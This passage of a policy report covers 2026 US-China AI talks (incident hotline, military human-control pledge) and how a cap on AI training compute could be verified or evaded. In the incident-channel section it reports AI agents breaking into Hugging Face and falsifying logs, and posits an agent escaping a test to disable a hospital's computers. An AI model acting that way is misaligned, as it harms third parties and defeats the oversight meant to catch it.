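Using the trade talks made sense because the two men already met regularly. But it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it by only two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

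On 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported both in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and the White House described them in similar terms. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

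This went further than any earlier agreement, but it required very little. The two governments had to meet again by November and eventually set up the channel. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The exchange wouldn't oblige anyone to adopt these practices, so an American company could learn about an excellent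 Chinese test and still release its model without running it.

### Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to map out an "action plan" for U.S.-China relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", Global Times reported. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

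Bessent described the military promise on CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

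These are different promises. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone can't choose its own target. If humans only have to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could order an attack and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets. Armies that want to use autonomous drones would presumably prefer the weaker promise.

It is also unclear whether Beijing thinks it has promised either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's broad remark about human control fits Bessent's account, but a Chinese general could also read it as requiring nothing new.

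The word "involved" is also a problem, because it covers an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to know which decisions the promise most needs to cover.

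After he got home, Trump also told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". Nobody has said what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails are only a plan for now, but if they include a cap on training or a required pause, they would be the first agreed limit on AI development.

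### Where the two accounts differ

The governments don't even agree on when the dialogue started. China's commerce ministry counts the September session as the first, while the American administration called the November talks inaugural, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That disagreement is minor. The differences over Shenzhen matter more, because each government is likely to feel bound only by what it says it agreed to.

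| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| First session | November | September, during trade talks |
| Next session, as announced in September | By November | In November |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control, with no written military promise |
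| New rules | "Joint guardrails" to come | No specific mechanism |

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November for the November round, but it is unconfirmed whether they met that day or what they decided if they did. A day later, the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) still described the military promise as unexplained by either side.

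### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Several things would have to happen before a warning did any good:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. The company tells an American government agency.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
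4. An American office tells its Chinese counterpart what happened and how to stop the agent.
5. Chinese officials decide whether to believe it.

A hotline can't carry a warning about an accident until the company involved notices it, which may take time. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

Once the company finds out, it needs a reason to tell the government. A company that has just damaged a foreign hospital has good legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. Paul Triolo, the consultant who criticises the chip controls, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. An effective channel would therefore need new rules, even though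 the channel itself puts no limit on what companies can build.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents require a notice. Earlier talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), the Hungarian report. Triolo suggests a much lower threshold that would cover an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital.

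Under Triolo's threshold, officials would hear about problems before they became disasters, but they might get so many notices that they stopped reading them. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, but some would arrive after the harm was done. The two governments could use both thresholds, sending routine reports about break-ins and urgent ones about damage.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, because the other side might otherwise take it for an attack, but it won't report an attack of its own. For deliberate attacks, the channel would be useful mainly when both governments want to stop the attacker, such as a criminal or terrorist. Bessent said the May protocol was meant for stopping attackers of this kind. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear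 command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly.

A hotline also needs someone to answer it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked who would sit at each end and whether an "incident" could include a stolen model or a market crash. Triolo thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even with staff in place, one side could refuse to pick up, as Beijing did when the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February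 2023.

Even if Chinese officials answer, they might not believe what they hear. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. The American office could help by sending technical evidence, such as records of the test and the addresses the agent used. But that evidence might reveal how the model works or where American security is weak, so officials would be tempted to send too little. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

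Some Chinese commentators have shown interest in settling these points. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two governments define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing, has also proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks.

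Shared definitions would be useful. If American officials think "loss of control" means an agent that resists being shut down, and Chinese officials think it means a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content, they will send each other the wrong warnings. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on penalties for failing to report. Without penalties, the channel depends on goodwill, but Yuyuan Tantian doesn't say what they should be or who would impose them.

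### What each side wants, and refuses

Trump wants to keep the American lead in AI and doesn't want other countries to write rules for American companies. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported, although he said it had bad elements that needed watching. The next day he announced the joint guardrails. The two statements conflict if taken literally, since guardrails are a form of control. He may mean that he would accept rules he negotiates with Xi but not rules from an international body. He also had domestic reasons to sound more careful, including growing technology outages and midterm voters' opposition to unlimited data centres.

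Beijing wants the kind of body that Trump rejects. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. Yuyuan Tantian likewise wants more countries to have a say. This position suits China's interests, because it would have more allies at the UN than in talks with Washington alone, but countries that could suffer from an AI accident also have a fair claim to be heard.

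China's foreign and commerce ministries object to the chip controls too, and Washington has shown no sign of trading them for safety promises. Bessent says that the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition", and that America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, TAG24 reported. That would help the two governments finish a modest agreement, such as an incident channel. Chips would be harder to keep out of negotiations over a limit on AI development, because the limit's effect on each country would depend on how many chips it had.

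The two sides may have more in common on testing. Abiri, the legal scholar who criticises deregulation, argued in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has already offered to exchange testing methods, and China regulates its own AI companies. Shared required tests would go well beyond anything agreed so far, because they would bind companies and could delay a release.

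### Near the limit, or a first step?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He believes China is close enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult for both. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

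Others see this as a beginning. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved on both sides and found them more optimistic than they had been a few months earlier.

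These people disagree less than it seems. McGuire also thinks dialogue could build confidence and help the governments understand the risks, and none of the optimists predicts a treaty soon. They differ mostly about whether small agreements lead to bigger ones.

The record so far offers some support to both optimists and skeptics. After Geneva, the two countries held no further formal talks on AI for two years. Then, in the six months after May 2026, they agreed to a dialogue, held a session, agreed to an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, made a military promise. That was much faster than before, but most of the progress was in announcements. The optimists' case would be stronger if the governments published a definition of an incident and named the offices that will handle one, because observers could then tell whether either government was keeping its word.

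McGuire's doubts apply more strongly to a limit on development. A government usually benefits from reporting an accident, since it avoids being blamed for an attack. But it could gain a military advantage by secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit, so its rival would want much better evidence of compliance than a phone call.

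## Could an agreed limit on AI development be verified?

The United States and China could probably find most data centres big enough to train a frontier model. They don't yet have a proven way to check what the chips inside are computing without exposing the owner's secrets. So they could verify part of a limit on AI development now, but verifying the rest would take a lot of engineering.

### What a limit could cover

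A cap on the total number of AI chips would be the simplest to check, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. It would also be the least selective, since it would restrict hospitals as well as AI laboratories. A cap on training compute is more selective because it limits only the number of computing operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train one model. If the cap is high, breaking it takes thousands of chips running for months, and they need a building, a power supply and a cooling system.

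Violating a limit on using AI for AI research, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, would leave almost no distinctive physical trace, because a model writing code for its successor runs on the same chips as a model writing code for a bank. To check compliance, an inspector would have to read the company's logs or question its staff.

Limits on military uses may be even harder to check. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its targets, and an army could change the software after an inspection. In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that small models are often enough for narrow military jobs, so monitoring large data centres wouldn't detect them.

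Most proposals limit compute, although the underlying concern is dangerous AI. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, uses a compute threshold as a proxy because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to regulate dangerous AI directly. Chips are also much easier to count than models, which anyone with the file can copy.

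### Checking a cap on training compute

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm that a country's declarations are accurate and that the activities it declares are allowed. They also have to confirm that the country has left nothing out. A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so even excellent inspections of declared sites would achieve little if nobody was looking for secret ones.

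Each country would start by declaring its large collections of AI chips, their owners and their locations. No international register exists, but outsiders could already check part of such a register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

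Software can help confirm where a chip is. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' identities and locations during American government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Google already tracks its own AI chips, two sources told Reuters.

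One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the sender. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law requiring location checks, says this method is accurate to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. That accuracy could show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not which building it is in.

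Nvidia's location tool also works only on chips whose owners cooperate. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American company's tool as the basis for a treaty, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that the tool had already drawn scrutiny in China. The two countries would need a tool that both had examined and that also worked on Huawei's chips.

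Counting new chips should be easier than finding old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Nobody does this for a treaty yet, but such inspections would need little new technology. But China's own chipmakers would have to let the inspectors in, after years of trying to become independent of foreigners. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today.

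Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and ask to see suspicious buildings at short notice. Satellite images can help them choose where to look. A prototype program that picks out data centres in these images found every test site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. An inspector standing in a data centre can't tell by looking whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check:

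- Security features inside the chips could keep a signed record of what they computed.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept their data and compare it with the declared work.
- Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, while power meters showed whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at the site.

Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot to test models confidentially with Anthropic. But the RAND team expects that attackers could hack the current versions. When the team wrote in July 2025, engineers hadn't built or stress-tested many of the other devices.

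The team also suggests whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all of them only one time in eight. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that hides a building well will probably also choose the people who work there carefully.

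If inspectors found something odd, they could ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand that the site pause. A proven violation could lead to sanctions, a loss of chip supplies or the other country dropping its own limits. The RAND team also lists cyber and military attacks as options, but hopes the threat of such attacks would make them unnecessary.

| Stage | Already exists | Prototype or pilot | Proposal |
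|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Public databases and companies' location software | | International chip register |
| Account for production | Companies' own records | | Inspectors at chip factories |
| Inspect sites | Satellites, and inspections under other treaties | Software that spots data centres | Inspections under an AI treaty |
| Check the computing | Security features in some chips, probably hackable | Confidential tests of models | Data taps, power accounting and reruns of training |
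| Respond to violations | Sanctions and export controls | | Agreed penalties |

### A hidden cluster

Suppose a government secretly sets up 10,000 H100 chips. At 2025 prices they would cost about $310 million. Ten thousand chips is also less than 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the site uses 40% of that capacity, it performs

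10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The site would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. The chips would draw about 7 megawatts, and the whole site about 10. The table shows the same calculation for sites of other sizes.

| Hidden H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
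| 100 | 0.07 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

How hard it is to detect cheating depends mostly on how high the cap is set. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow about twice the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. To break it within a year, a government would have to hide roughly 80,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would be very difficult to hide. It would draw around 150 megawatts, including its servers and network equipment, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

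A cap of 10²⁶ operations would be much harder to verify, because 10,000 chips could break it in 290 days. A site that size would draw 10 megawatts, which is roughly the point where satellite detection starts to fail. It would probably still have cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help, because smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

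Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can yet rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The long running time does help inspectors, because somebody has to keep the site working. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the training run 419 times in 54 days. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours. Technicians would have to come and go for months, and any of them might reveal the site's existence.

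The seabed is a poor place to hide a data centre, even though a Chinese company, Highlander, already runs commercial ones there. Technicians can't easily replace a cable underwater, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables a large site would need. Teague and colleagues think anyone cheating on an agreement would do better to hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory.

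Better algorithms weaken the result much more than better concealment does. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the hidden site could train it in under 11 months instead of eight years. To keep restricting the same abilities, the two countries would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they did, smaller sites could exceed it.

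A government could also split the chips between ten sites of 1,000, which would be much harder to see from above. Developers usually keep chips close together because they exchange data constantly during training. Low-bandwidth methods let each site work alone for longer and send less data to the others. The network would still probably be slower than a single site, and it would need more buildings and more people to keep the secret. But treaty monitors would miss it if they looked only for large buildings.

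### Missiles and germs

Nuclear arms control worked best when it limited things the other side could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A similar arrangement could work at chip factories.

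Inspections of declared nuclear sites have also failed. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites regularly during the 1980s, but they discovered how large its secret weapons programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat. Washington suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's former leaders, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

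A large AI training run needs factories, power and buildings, much like a missile programme. A better algorithm is more like a biological weapon, because a small team can develop it in an ordinary office and the same work has peaceful uses. An AI treaty without inspections would probably be violated in secret, as the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty that only counted chips would miss much of what makes AI more capable, including better algorithms.

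### MIRI's treaty

The most detailed proposal for covering both comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would start as the only members of its executive council and would pressure other countries to join.

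The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a very low ceiling, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI for things like self-driving cars.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would break that limit in three days, too quickly for anyone to detect it in progress. To prevent this, MIRI's team proposes that nobody be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Under the same assumptions, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

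A container of 100 chips could reach the limit in 290 days, so inspectors would have to find illegal clusters as small as a container. A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to check. The team would combine chip tracking, spying, electricity records and inspections, but admits that nobody can predict how well this would work.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the cap. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This ban is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, because inspectors can't observe ideas the way they can observe data centers. The ban would also give governments a reason to watch scientists. The team accepts that this power could help authoritarian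 rulers, but thinks that letting a handful of people control superintelligence would be a greater danger.

The team acknowledges that governments aren't ready for this. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages. It also concedes that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, which would be very hard to accept for anyone who doesn't share MIRI's view of the risk.

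### Contain and verify

People who want America to win the race may also need verification. The "contain and verify" argument starts from a scenario in which America builds powerful AI first, and safely, but China could still build its own later. If Chinese AI could disrupt America's nuclear command even occasionally, Americans would take little comfort from having AI that could do the same to China more reliably.

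Even after winning a race to build advanced AI, the United States would want China never to reach certain abilities, and would need to know that China had stopped trying. China has the same interest in stopping the United States. Whichever country won, each would still need a way to check that the other wasn't building dangerous AI. If they had that method earlier, they could use it to avoid the race.

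Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage could reply that a superintelligence would find and stop any Chinese project by itself, if America were willing to risk relying on it. A cheaper alternative is to preserve America's lead with export controls and very strong security, which Scher and Thiergart say may make an agreement unnecessary. Those measures could slow China down, but they wouldn't reveal what China was building at home.

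The argument gives good reason to fund verification research now, whichever policy one prefers. It is less convincing about China's willingness to stop, since Beijing would probably insist that any limits also apply to the United States.

### Secrecy, enforcement and time

American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models on a huge scale, and a treaty could bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on sealed computers that reveal only whether a model has passed. This would work if the computers were secure, but a single flaw could let a spy steal the model. America has more to lose from such a leak because its models are better. MIRI's team also lists leaks among the drawbacks of its proposed treaty.

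A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. The RAND team replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so this risk needn't prevent an agreement.

Enforcement would be difficult because nobody can force a nuclear power to obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where America and China can both veto a response. Countries can also suspend their participation in a treaty, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The most realistic punishment for breaking an AI treaty would be for the other side to resume its own development.

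That threat is strong because a country with a million declared chips has 100 times as much compute as the hidden site in the example. In principle, it could match 290 days of secret work in about three days, although it would be hard to use so many chips for one training run. A country that cheated would therefore gain little unless its secret model gave it a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. But leaving the chips in place also makes it easier for either country to break the treaty openly and quickly, as MIRI's team acknowledges, while destroying them would slow both the violation and the response.

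A country may hold back once it is confident enough that its rival will too, so verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be ready in time. Engineers still have to build and test much of the equipment, and some of the strongest checks may require new chips. Meanwhile, AI hardware is spreading. MIRI's team thinks governments probably don't have large secret sites yet but may build them as they come to see AI as more important.

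The RAND team doubts that countries can hold AI below a fixed level forever, because chips keep improving and algorithms keep needing less compute. It sees verification mainly as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before they spread. MIRI wants a much longer halt, so its proposed treaty has to restrict research as well as chips. A limit lasting a few years would be easier to verify, but it would help only if people used the time well.

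Washington and Beijing haven't agreed on any limit, but they could start testing the monitoring equipment now. For example, they could install the proposed devices on a small cluster with no valuable models on it and invite engineers from both countries to try to fool the devices.
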